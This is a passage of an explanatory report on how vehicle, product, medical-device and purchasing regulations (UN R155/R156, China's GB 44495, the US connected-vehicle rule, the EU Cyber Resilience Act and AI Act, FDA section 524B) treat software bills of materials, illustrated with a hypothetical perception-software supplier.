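R155 does not mention SBOMs or dependency pinning. Whether "best practices" include them depends on the authority that assesses the carmaker. Authorities must share their assessment criteria with one another through a secure database, which should make their decisions more consistent over time, but suppliers can't access it.

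Carmakers submit a formal set of documents to the authority, including a description of how they considered their supply chain. They may keep supporting material, such as an SBOM, on their own premises as long as inspectors can see it. At least once a year, they must also report what their monitoring has found. The authority can refuse an approval if it receives too little information, and can withdraw the certificate later. R155 gives car owners and the public no right to see these documents or reports.

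A carmaker's management system must cover the risks to a vehicle type until the last car of that type is off the road, but the carmaker has to keep the supporting material available for only ten years after production ends. If a model goes out of production in 2033, the carmaker could discard the material in 2043 and still be responsible for cars on the road in 2050. Somebody would then have to analyse the old software to find out whether it contains pixjpeg.

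### Software versions under UN Regulation 156

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires a carmaker to have a second certificate, this one for its software update management system. According to *UNECE R156*, a glossary entry from the software company itemis, the carmaker must always have proof of the software version in each of its vehicle types.

For each update, the carmaker must record its purpose, the vehicle functions it may affect, whether any of them are subject to an approval, and how and under what conditions the update can run. Zastrow (2021), in slides from the carmaker Stellantis, also lists confirmation that the update "has undergone adequate verification and validation procedures". An untested emergency patch is therefore a legal problem as well as a safety problem.

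The regulation ties software to approvals with an identification number called the RXSWIN, where X is the number of another UN regulation. For example, the R157SWIN covers the software relevant to automated lane keeping, which is the subject of Regulation 157. According to the testing company UL, the carmaker defines the number and an inspector can read it out of the car. For each number, the carmaker keeps a register of the relevant software versions, with hashes or similar data for checking that nobody has altered them.

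This register resembles a lock file but records less detail. Its entry for lightwatch 2.1.0 could be the hash of the finished program, which would change if anybody rebuilt the program with another release of framekit or pixjpeg. The hash is therefore tied to particular library versions but doesn't name them. An engineer who has only the register can prove that a car runs lightwatch 2.1.0 but can't tell whether it contains pixjpeg.

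R156 does not mention SBOMs or pinning either, but it gives suppliers a practical reason to pin. If Northlane does not pin its dependencies and builds "version 2.1.0" twice, the two files may have different hashes, in which case only one will match the register.

Both regulations are still changing. A new series of amendments to R156 may require carmakers to change their update management systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025). In May 2026, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the UK proposed further amendments to both regulations (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN Regulation No. 156*). The same month, a UN task force set up a group to develop separate approvals for components. Only carmakers can currently obtain R155 approval, so a supplier like Northlane may have to answer similar questions from every customer.

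### How carmakers use ISO/SAE 21434

R155 sets goals but doesn't prescribe methods, and for those carmakers usually turn to the industry standard ISO/SAE 21434. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the UK's approval authority, notes that R155 corresponds closely to this standard and R156 to another, ISO 24089. ISO/SAE 21434 is not compulsory under R155, where it appears only in a footnote as an example of what an authority's assessors should know.

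Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers list the ways an attacker could harm a system, rate the risk of each, and derive security requirements from the results. A carmaker and its supplier sign a cybersecurity interface agreement that states who does which part, much like the development interface agreement in ISO 26262. Open-source projects are a problem for both agreements because there is usually no supplier to sign them.

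The standard therefore has separate requirements for off-the-shelf components, a category that includes open-source libraries. It does not assume that their developers followed the standard. The engineers who integrate such a component must gather its security documentation and check three things:

1. The component can meet the security requirements they have assigned to it.
2. It suits the specific use they have in mind.
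3. The documentation is good enough to support the rest of their security work.

If a component's documentation falls short, the developers using it have to do the missing work themselves. For framekit, Northlane's engineers might test how it handles malformed pictures and then monitor its bug list. Medical device rules treat SOUP similarly, although the vehicle rules aim to resist attackers rather than tolerate accidental faults.

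ISO/SAE 21434 comes closer than the UN regulations to requiring an SBOM. A company must keep the configuration information needed to maintain a product's security until support ends, and the standard gives a bill of materials as an example. The standard also suggests archiving the build environment, which would preserve the compiler and libraries as well as the list of them.

### China's GB 44495

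China has its own mandatory standard, GB 44495-2024, which took effect for new vehicle types on 1 January 2026. Types that already had approval have until January 2028 to comply. Like R155, the standard requires a management system that covers risks from suppliers. It also sets technical requirements for the vehicle and the tests for checking them.

One of these requirements is more specific about known flaws than anything in R155. Systems that connect the car to the outside, such as remote control functions and authorised third-party apps, must not contain a serious flaw that a recognised vulnerability database published more than six months earlier, unless the carmaker has removed the flaw or reduced the danger in another way.

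A carmaker can hardly meet this requirement without an inventory of the components in those systems, although the standard does not prescribe an SBOM. The pixjpeg flaw would probably fall outside the requirement if lightwatch only processed the car's own camera images, but the requirement would cover the same decoder in an app that shows pictures from a phone.

*China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban* (Kong, 2026) reports that a separate mandatory Chinese standard will require new vehicles with driver assistance to support continuous safety monitoring, data recording and remote management. A remote management channel is an attractive target for attackers, so the standard will add to the systems that a carmaker has to protect.

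### The US rule on Chinese and Russian software

The US connected-vehicle rule restricts software based on who made it, while the UN regulations set standards for how carmakers manage it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the US rule in January 2025 because it feared that China or Russia could collect data from American cars or take control of them remotely.

The current text, eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025), prohibits carmakers from knowingly importing or selling cars with certain software that Chinese or Russian entities designed, developed, manufactured or supplied. Starting with model year 2027, the prohibition covers software in connectivity systems, which handle radio communication above 450 megahertz (such as cellular, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth), and in automated driving systems that can perform the whole driving task (Level 3 and above). A similar ban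 on connectivity hardware starts with model year 2030. Carmakers under Chinese or Russian control need special permission to sell cars with these systems, even if all the software comes from elsewhere.

"Knowingly" includes being aware that something is highly probable and deliberately avoiding the facts. A carmaker that receives an SBOM with runnet's dependencies marked "unknown" would therefore be unwise not to investigate further.

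The final rule sets no minimum share of Chinese or Russian code below which software is acceptable, so one prohibited module makes the whole driving software suite prohibited. In *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), which explains the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security argues that a minimum would let companies pad a program with extra code until the prohibited share looked small.

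#### Open-source code and neural networks

The ban does not apply to open-source software whose full source code is available for anyone to use, change and redistribute. The bureau declined to consider where a project's contributors live, writing that it was "not well placed" to judge individual contributors and would rely on the openness of the code to expose malicious ones.

That reliance is reasonable for a rule about ownership, since a ban by nationality would remove much of the software cars run on. But it has limits, because nobody found the xz backdoor by reading the code. A carmaker that complies with the US rule still needs its own checks on open-source components.

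Two cases are harder to classify. The first is a neural network with downloadable weights. According to the bureau's explanation, a network does not count as open source unless its makers share all its source code and training data. If a Chinese laboratory had published the weights of streetbase, the backbone of Northlane's pedestrian detector, but not the millions of pictures used to train it, the exemption would not apply. The regulation itself mentions only source code, so the condition about training data comes from the explanation.

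The second is a private copy, such as one an American company makes by adapting Baidu's Apollo without publishing its changes. Under the regulation, open-source software loses its exemption if it has been modified "for proprietary purposes and not redistributed or shared". But the bureau says that customisation within the terms of the open-source licence does not count as modification, and Apollo's licence allows private changes. The company would be wise to ask the bureau for an advisory opinion, which it normally gives within 60 days.

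#### Old code and its repairs

Software components that existed before 17 March 2026 are also exempt, as long as no company under Chinese or Russian control maintains or alters them after that date. Carmakers therefore don't have to trace who wrote decades-old code. But a security fix written by the original Chinese supplier is legally risky, because the repaired component would no longer be exempt.

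The bureau set the date a year after the rule took effect so that companies could take over the rights to such code and maintain it themselves. A carmaker that didn't must write the repair itself, pay a permitted company to do it, or apply for an authorisation. Leaving the old version unchanged is the easiest way to keep the exemption, but it is the worst option for security.

#### What became of the SBOM

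Carmakers must send the bureau a declaration of conformity at least 60 days before they first import or sell each model year of a car that contains covered software with some foreign involvement. In it, a responsible person certifies that the company has investigated and that none of this software comes from a prohibited source. Wilful violations can lead to a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

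The draft of September 2024 would have made carmakers submit an SBOM with this declaration. Companies objected that the draft asked for more detail than automatic tools provide, that they could not collect it in time for model year 2027, and that they would have to share trade secrets. The bureau dropped the submission and cut the required details:

| Detail | Draft, September 2024 | Final rule, January 2025 |
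|---|---|---|
| Author, timestamp, component name, supplier | Submit | Keep, for proprietary additions only |
| Version, hash, package URL, other unique identifier | Submit | Not required |
| Dependencies between components | Submit | Not required |

The carmaker can keep the remaining details "either through an SBOM or otherwise". It must keep its business records for ten years and produce evidence when the bureau asks.

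The remaining record is enough to check a supplier's nationality but almost useless for finding security flaws, because it has no versions to compare with an advisory and leaves out unmodified open-source libraries such as pixjpeg. One commenter had suggested that the bureau could use the SBOMs to look for known vulnerabilities, but the final rule gave up that option. Leaving the inventories with the carmakers does have some security benefit, since a central collection covering nearly every new car would be valuable to an attacker.

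A software update alone does not require a new declaration, but the carmaker has to correct its existing one if it finds an error or omission that could mislead the bureau about where the software came from.

#### Ford's Nautilus

The first well-known difficulty was over where software is installed. Ford builds the Lincoln Nautilus in China for the American market. Its software developers are in the US, but workers install the software in China, so the car needs government authorisation, according to *Ford, other automakers seek licenses for China-built models* (Ma, 2026), which cites a Reuters report. The rule covers software suppliers as well as developers, and the bureau's examples treat a Chinese contract manufacturer that installs software as a supplier of that software.

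Other carmakers also sought authorisation, according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026). Ford expected to start importing the 2027 model in January 2027. The bureau doesn't publish its decisions on individual applications, so other companies can't use them to learn which safeguards it accepts.

An SBOM would not have revealed the problem, because every author and supplier it lists could be American. A signed record of where the factory loads the software would be more relevant. Congress may go further. *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties* (Yu, 2026) describes proposed legislation with ownership thresholds that could affect carmakers headquartered outside China.

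### A carmaker buys a perception module

Suppose a carmaker builds lightwatch into a Level 3 car for sale in Germany and the United States. Northlane is a European company, so lightwatch is foreign software in the US.

In Germany, only the carmaker is accountable to the approval authority. The Vehicle Certification Agency expects carmakers to pass security requirements on to suppliers whose products could endanger the vehicle, and carmakers normally do this through contracts. Northlane therefore owes the carmaker whatever their contract specifies, and Corvid, which makes runnet, owes its own customers whatever they have negotiated. The volunteers who maintain framekit and pixjpeg have no obligations to any of them.

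If the contract doesn't mention SBOMs, Northlane can refuse to supply one without breaking R155 or R156. The carmaker would still have to manage the risk from components it can't see. Before it signs, it should therefore ask for an SBOM with every release, prompt notice of flaws and a deadline for repairs.

In the US, the carmaker has to consider each component separately:

| Component | Status under the US rule | What the carmaker needs |
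|---|---|---|
| lightwatch | Covered | Author, timestamp, component name and supplier |
| framekit and pixjpeg | Exempt as open source | Confirmation that nobody has made proprietary changes to them |
| runnet | Covered if any foreign company has an interest in it | The same details, and Corvid's answer about its "unknown" contents |
| signalnet | Covered, with its producer withheld | Solid assurance that the producer has no prohibited ties |

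Northlane can meet the requirement in the last row without revealing its trade secret to the carmaker. A supplier may send confidential evidence directly to the bureau, and the carmaker may rely on an independent assessor's report. The carmaker still signs the declaration, so it needs enough evidence to believe the assurance. If the car had only Level 2 driver assistance, the rule would not cover lightwatch but would still cover the car's connectivity software.

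When the pixjpeg flaw becomes public, R155 requires the carmaker to deal with it "within a reasonable timeframe" if the risk calls for a response. Northlane sends a repaired lightwatch, and the carmaker tests it and records the update under R156. The American declaration does not change. The carmaker must tell owners the purpose of an over-the-air update, but neither UN regulation requires it to name pixjpeg.

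### An owner adds openpilot to a finished car

Openpilot's driving software is added to a car after the car has been approved. The owner buys a device from comma.ai, mounts it on the windscreen and connects it to the car's internal network. The car's own control units keep their software.

R155 and R156 put duties on the carmaker, and comma.ai isn't seeking approval for a vehicle type. The carmaker must protect any "dedicated environments" it provides in the car for aftermarket software, but openpilot runs on its own device. Installing openpilot doesn't change the car's RXSWIN, so an inspector who reads it will see the approved steering software, even though commands from an unapproved program may be steering the car.

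The regulation affects openpilot indirectly. R155's list of threats includes diagnostic plugs that manipulate the vehicle, and unauthorised hardware that intercepts and alters messages between two parts of the car. Openpilot's hardware works similarly, though with the owner's consent. A carmaker that protects steering commands with a secret key will block both thieves and openpilot, and R155 has no exception for equipment that the owner wants.

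The owner is subject to national law on modified vehicles. In Germany, for example, a car loses its operating permit if a modification is likely to endanger other road users. Comma.ai's notice for openpilot makes users responsible for complying with local law. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may cover the device as a separate product.

Under the US connected-vehicle rule, openpilot does not count as an automated driving system because it is only a Level 2 system, so Comma.ai does not have to file a declaration for its driving software. The position would be different for a company that added Level 3 or 4 software to finished cars and sold them or ran them as taxis. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts such a company as a manufacturer because it considers aftermarket driving software as dangerous as factory software.

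The device's wireless modem is less clear-cut. The definition of a connectivity system includes items installed "in or on" a finished vehicle, and the bureau wrote that the rule is not limited to built-in technology. So a Chinese-made modem for such a device could fall under the hardware ban, which starts in 2029 for parts that don't belong to a vehicle model year.

American vehicle safety law also applies to add-on equipment. In October 2016 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered comma.ai to answer questions about the safety of its first product, a driver-assistance kit. The company cancelled the kit and published its software as openpilot the following month. A maker of vehicle equipment must recall a product with a safety defect but does not need approval before it starts selling, so the first official review of an add-on driving system may come after a crash.

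## What product law and government purchasing require

The UN vehicle regulations don't mention SBOMs, and the American connected-vehicle rule dropped its requirement for one. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act and section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act explicitly mention SBOMs. The EU law covers most products that contain software and can connect to a device or network, and section 524B covers medical devices that can go online. Neither applies to an ordinary new car, but the EU law applies to some of the software and equipment around it.

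### What the Cyber Resilience Act asks of a manufacturer

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) treats software sold on its own as a product. If Northlane, besides supplying carmakers, sells lightwatch to a company that makes pavement delivery robots, Northlane has legal duties of its own, whatever its contract with that company says.

One duty is to draw up an SBOM, in a common machine-readable format, that covers "at the very least the top-level dependencies". For lightwatch, those are framekit, runnet and perhaps signalnet. Pixjpeg, the decoder with the flaw, is inside framekit, so Northlane can leave it out and still comply. CISA and its partners, seven of which are agencies of EU countries, now ask for every component, but their guidance doesn't change the law. The European Commission could require a full list, because the Act lets it specify the SBOM's format and elements.

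Signalnet's status is uncertain because the Act defines software as the part of a system that "consists of computer code". A file of neural-network weights is not obviously code, and a training dataset is even less so.

The SBOM goes into the product's technical documentation, which Northlane must keep for at least ten years. Authorities can ask for it, but the public has no right to it. The robot maker is in a better position, because a supplier whose product goes into other products must give the buyer the information it needs for its own compliance. The Act doesn't require this information to be an SBOM, so the robot maker should ask for one in the contract.

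Manufacturers must also exercise due diligence on third-party components, including open-source ones that nobody sells. The Act's preamble suggests four checks:

- Look for the CE marking, the label with which a manufacturer declares that its product meets EU rules.
- Look at the component's history of security updates.
- Search public vulnerability databases for it.
- Carry out additional security tests.

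These checks are much better at finding neglected components than malicious ones. LiteLLM is updated often, and no public database could have listed version 1.107.0 in the first minutes after its release. A test that monitored the package's network traffic might have caught it. The list doesn't include checking who built a file or whether it is the version somebody reviewed, and the Act doesn't mention pinning.

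The requirements on known flaws are stricter. A manufacturer may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker could use under practical conditions. If lightwatch never calls the flawed decoder, Northlane can argue that it may keep selling. The analysis behind a VEX statement therefore becomes legal evidence, and a careless "not affected" claim could put the company in breach.

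When Northlane finds a flaw in a component, it must fix its own product, tell the component's maintainers and share any repair it has written. These duties apply to pixjpeg even if the SBOM omits it, which is a good reason to list more than the law requires. The volunteers may get a free repair, but they may also get the same report from dozens of manufacturers.

Manufacturers must support a product for as long as people can be expected to use it, and for at least five years unless its expected life is shorter. They must also provide security updates separately from new features where technically feasible. This favours the approach that best suits safety evidence, which is to lock all component versions, repair one component and retest what the repair affects.

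National authorities can impose fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher limit for companies with a turnover above €600 million.

### Reporting within 24 hours

The Act came into force in December 2024 but applies in stages. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives 11 December 2027 as the start of most duties, including the SBOM requirement. Products sold before then are exempt unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them, and a security update usually doesn't count as a substantial modification. The exemption applies to individual units, not designs, so a robot sold in January 2028 must comply even if its design dates from 2025.

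Reporting began earlier, on 11 September 2026, and also covers products already on the market (Jones Day, 2026). Manufacturers report through a single online platform, which passes each report to ENISA and to national incident-response teams. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) described the platform as live three days after reporting began.

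Two kinds of event trigger a reporting deadline. One is an actively exploited vulnerability, meaning a flaw that there is reliable evidence an attacker has used. A flaw that researchers find in pixjpeg doesn't count until there is such evidence. The other is a severe incident, which includes malicious code getting into a product or into the channel a company uses to send updates.

The October attack on LiteLLM fits the second description. The maintainers learned of it at about 13:00 UTC on 21 October, nearly six weeks after the duty began. The following table applies the deadlines in ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026):

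| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident | LiteLLM's October release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | 13:00 UTC, 22 October |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | 13:00 UTC, 24 October |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix is available | One month after the fuller notification | 24 November |

It is less clear whether the Act covers the free LiteLLM package. The Act treats open-source software as a commercial product only if its maker earns money from it or intends to earn money from related services. LiteLLM's makers sell a separate enterprise edition, which may or may not meet this test.

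The reporting duty can extend to the development toolchain, because an incident can be severe if it affects how a company develops or maintains its product in a way that could put users at greater risk. If a compromised scanner stole Northlane's update credentials, Northlane might have to report the theft even though the scanner never ran in a robot.

For 15 months, manufacturers must report exploited flaws but don't have to keep the inventory that would show them which flaws their products have. The reporting deadline runs from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the flaw, so a company that doesn't know what its product contains can take longer to find and report an exploited flaw and still meet the deadline. Its customers remain exposed in the meantime.

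Volunteers who publish code without earning money from it have no duties under the Act, and neither does a package registry merely for hosting their work. Foundations and companies that support important open-source projects over the long term are "open-source software stewards". They have lighter duties, including some reporting, and authorities can't fine them. Small companies also can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, though they can be for missing the later ones.

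### What the exclusions leave uncovered

The Act does not apply to products that come under the EU's vehicle type-approval regulation or its two medical device regulations, or to products that have a certificate under its aviation safety law. Lawmakers explained that those sectors already have cybersecurity rules. The wording matters for products on the edge:

| Product | Does the Act apply? | Reason |
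|---|---|---|
| A new car, and lightwatch as a part made for it | No | The vehicle regulation covers cars and the components intended for them |
| Lightwatch in a pavement delivery robot | Yes | The robot does not need vehicle type approval |
| An add-on driving computer like comma.ai's, if sold in the EU | Probably | It is a connected product outside the car's approval |
| An infusion pump | No | The medical device regulation covers it |
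| Flight software with an aviation certificate | No | The certificate excludes it |
| A small camera drone without such a certificate | Probably | The exclusion requires a certificate |
| A commercial security scanner for build servers | Yes | It is a separate software product |

Cars therefore have no SBOM duty under either the Act or the UN regulations, and the 24-hour rule does not apply to them. If attackers exploited a flaw in lightwatch, Northlane would have a day to report it for the robots, while R155 requires a carmaker to report its monitoring results at least once a year. This difference is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a car can do far more harm than a delivery robot. The argument for the exclusion is that an authority examines a carmaker's security management before the car goes on sale, whereas the makers of most products under the Act can assess themselves.

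The exclusion also means that Northlane's commercial scanner and operating system come with the Act's protections, but its own product for carmakers doesn't. Northlane will probably maintain one SBOM for both markets, since the code is the same. A carmaker that asks for the SBOM may therefore get it at little extra cost, though nothing guarantees this.

### Medical devices in the United States

Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) dates section 524B to December 2022. The section applies to "cyber devices", which the trade magazine 24x7 describes as devices that contain software, connect to the internet and have features that attackers could exploit. A manufacturer that applies to sell one must provide three things, as 24x7 lists them:

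1. A plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device is on sale
2. Processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure
3. An SBOM that includes commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components

For the infusion pump that stores its dose limits in recordbox, the SBOM complements the SOUP table because a hospital's software could check the SBOM against a new advisory.

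Hogan Lovells reports that the FDA counts hospital networks among the "related systems" in the second item. A pump maker may therefore have to consider what happens if the server that sends dose limits to the pumps is compromised, even if the pump itself is secure.

In February 2026, the FDA reissued its guidance on how to comply with the section (FDA, 2026), replacing the June 2025 edition. NSF (2026) found no new technical requirements in the new edition, which mainly updates references to the agency's quality rules. Those rules now build on the international standard ISO 13485. Because the section is legally binding and the guidance is not, a manufacturer could defend an unusual SBOM format but can't omit the SBOM.

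The section is effective mostly because the FDA judges the plan and the SBOM before the device goes on sale. A missing SBOM can put an application on hold during the first technical screening, according to Blue Goat Cyber, a company that sells security services to device makers. MedDeviceGuide reports that the section took effect on 29 March 2023 and that the FDA began refusing to accept incomplete applications on 1 October of that year. A delayed launch costs a manufacturer money immediately, while a fine under the EU's Act is a possibility some years away.

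A check before sale doesn't cover devices already in use. A pump that the FDA cleared in 2019 needs no SBOM under section 524B unless the manufacturer makes a change that requires a new application. Hospitals keep equipment for many years, so the oldest software they use can be the least documented.

After a sale, the government can use the False Claims Act, the subject of Morgan Lewis' article, to recover money from companies that deceived it. In July 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies systems with cybersecurity weaknesses and misrepresented the systems' security. The allegations covered sales from 2016 onwards and did not depend on section 524B. The case suggests that a false statement about security can be more expensive than an honest gap in an SBOM.

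### The AI Act and third-party components

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. Friedman and Leiserson note that the Act requires technical documentation describing the system's software components, training methods, datasets and the origin of the data, but does not require an AIBOM. A company could therefore meet the requirement with a long text document that no program can search for streetbase 1.2.

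The AI Act also requires the maker of a high-risk system and any company that supplies it with components or tools to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs to comply. The rule exempts components under a free and open-source licence, apart from general-purpose AI models. If Northlane had built a medical detector on streetbase, it could not have used the rule to get a list of training pictures from the university laboratory. Roadframe, which sells the nightwalk photographs, would have weaker grounds to refuse such a request.

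Most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements don't apply to AI systems in type-approved vehicles, but the Commission has to take them into account when it writes future vehicle rules. Until it does, walkernet's makers have no duty under the AI Act to document its components for a carmaker, so whether they do so depends on their contract with the carmaker.

The AI Act's high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026, and from August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Device makers will need to confirm which date applies to them.

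A product can also fall under both the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and its AI Act. If it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, it counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. It must still meet the AI Act's separate requirements on accuracy and robustness.

### US federal purchasing

The American government tried to spread SBOMs mainly through its own purchasing. In May 2021, President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 after attackers hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network-management software, which several agencies used. The order led to the NTIA list of minimum elements and planned for suppliers to give government buyers an SBOM for each product.

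From September 2022, the Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for federal agencies, required them to collect a signed statement, or attestation, in which a software supplier confirmed that it followed certain secure development practices. An agency could also ask for an SBOM but didn't have to. CISA published the standard attestation form in March 2024.

An attestation takes less work to produce than an SBOM but is much harder to check. A buyer can search lightwatch's SBOM for pixjpeg, but has only Northlane's promise to go on when Northlane signs an attestation. In January 2025 Biden ordered suppliers to submit evidence with the form so that CISA could verify it, but President Trump cancelled the verification scheme in June. In January 2026 the budget office withdrew the general attestation policy, arguing that it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Each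 agency now decides, based on its own view of the risk, whether to use the form or ask for an SBOM.

The government's technical advice has become more demanding while its purchasing rules have become looser. An agency that asks for an SBOM can require the 2026 minimum elements from CISA and its partners in the contract.

### Proposals for an AIBOM requirement

Advice on AI is voluntary too, including the G7 list of May 2026 and the guidance on AI supply chains that the NSA (the American signals intelligence agency) and allied agencies published in March. In June, Friedman and Leiserson proposed turning such advice into a purchasing requirement in stages. Friedman is an advocate with unusual experience of what went wrong, because he led the US government's SBOM work at NTIA and CISA.

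They think governments can't simply require AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) today, because nobody agrees on what one must contain. Every buyer would ask for something different, and companies would fight the requirement instead of improving it. But if a specification were written with no buyers waiting for it, the work could drag on for years as an academic exercise.

Their model legal language therefore has two steps. Contractors would first keep an internal inventory of the software, models, datasets, tools and services in each AI system they sell to the government. They would not have to hand it over, but it would have to be good enough to assess a newly discovered problem promptly. Meanwhile, an official would have 540 days to finalise the minimum elements of an AIBOM with industry and researchers. Purchasing rules would have to require an AIBOM within a further 180 days, making the whole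 process about two years long.

The first step has precedents. The payment card industry already requires companies that handle card data to keep an inventory of third-party software components, without prescribing its format. A similar rule for walkernet would require Northlane to be able to say whether it used streetbase 1.2, but would let it keep the rest of its training record private.

As long as the inventory stays inside the company, the buyer has only the supplier's word that it exists, the same problem that weakened federal attestations. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge this and rely on contract law and false-claims law to punish lies. Those laws may deter a supplier that knows its inventory is empty, but they do little about the more common problem with SBOMs, which is a supplier that wrongly believes its inventory is complete.

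### Whether the pressure works

Legal pressure gets companies to produce SBOMs. The developers of wolfSSL, an encryption library, added an SBOM generator to help users comply with the Cyber Resilience Act, for example. Friedman and Leiserson cite a tracker that listed 88 SBOM-related standards and regulations in June 2026. They also count more than 24 tools whose makers signed up to present them at a CISA event in 2024. Few companies would build such tools if no customer were required to have an SBOM.

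There is less evidence that anybody uses the resulting SBOMs. O'Donoghue and colleagues reviewed a survey in which fewer than a quarter of practitioners actively used them. The survey predates the Cyber Resilience Act's first deadlines, so it can't show whether the law has changed habits.

SBOMs can also be wrong or incomplete, and a rule that accepts any well-formed file gives a manufacturer no reason to choose a better tool. The Cyber Resilience Act partly addresses this with a fine of up to €5 million or 1% of turnover for giving an authority incomplete or misleading information when it asks. But the authority has to notice that something is missing, and comparing an SBOM with the finished program takes skilled staff.

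Most of the work an SBOM creates comes after it is produced, although critics who call SBOMs paperwork are usually thinking of the work of producing them. Northlane's build server can write lightwatch's SBOM in seconds. If a scanner then raises 200 alerts and an engineer needs half an hour for each, checking them takes 100 hours. If 92% of the alerts are false, as in the sample that Zhou and colleagues checked, 92 of those hours go to flaws that don't matter. A small supplier could reasonably ask whether the time would be better spent on testing.

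Friedman and Leiserson concede part of the criticism. They write that the new records "do not, in and of themselves, significantly improve customer supply chain security", and that the benefit comes from responding faster when new information arrives. CISA and its partners similarly call SBOMs a necessary step that won't solve every problem. Both replies are fair, but they imply that a law should be judged by the response it produces.

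By that standard, the Cyber Resilience Act is better designed than the old American purchasing policy. It requires manufacturers to produce an SBOM, repair flaws, support the product for years and report attacks within a day. Those duties give manufacturers their own reasons to want a good inventory. Section 524B also requires both an SBOM and a plan for dealing with flaws. In the federal attestations, suppliers described their conduct but gave buyers no inventory to search when a new flaw appeared.

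None of these laws requires an inventory of the development toolchain, so they would have done little to help companies find the malicious LiteLLM releases on their laptops and build servers.

Better evidence on the EU's approach will take time. The Commission must report on the reporting platform by September 2028 and on the whole Act by December 2030. By the second report, authorities will have three years of SBOMs to examine. The Act lets them collect SBOMs for whole categories of products to find out which components Europe depends on most, which no single manufacturer could do alone.
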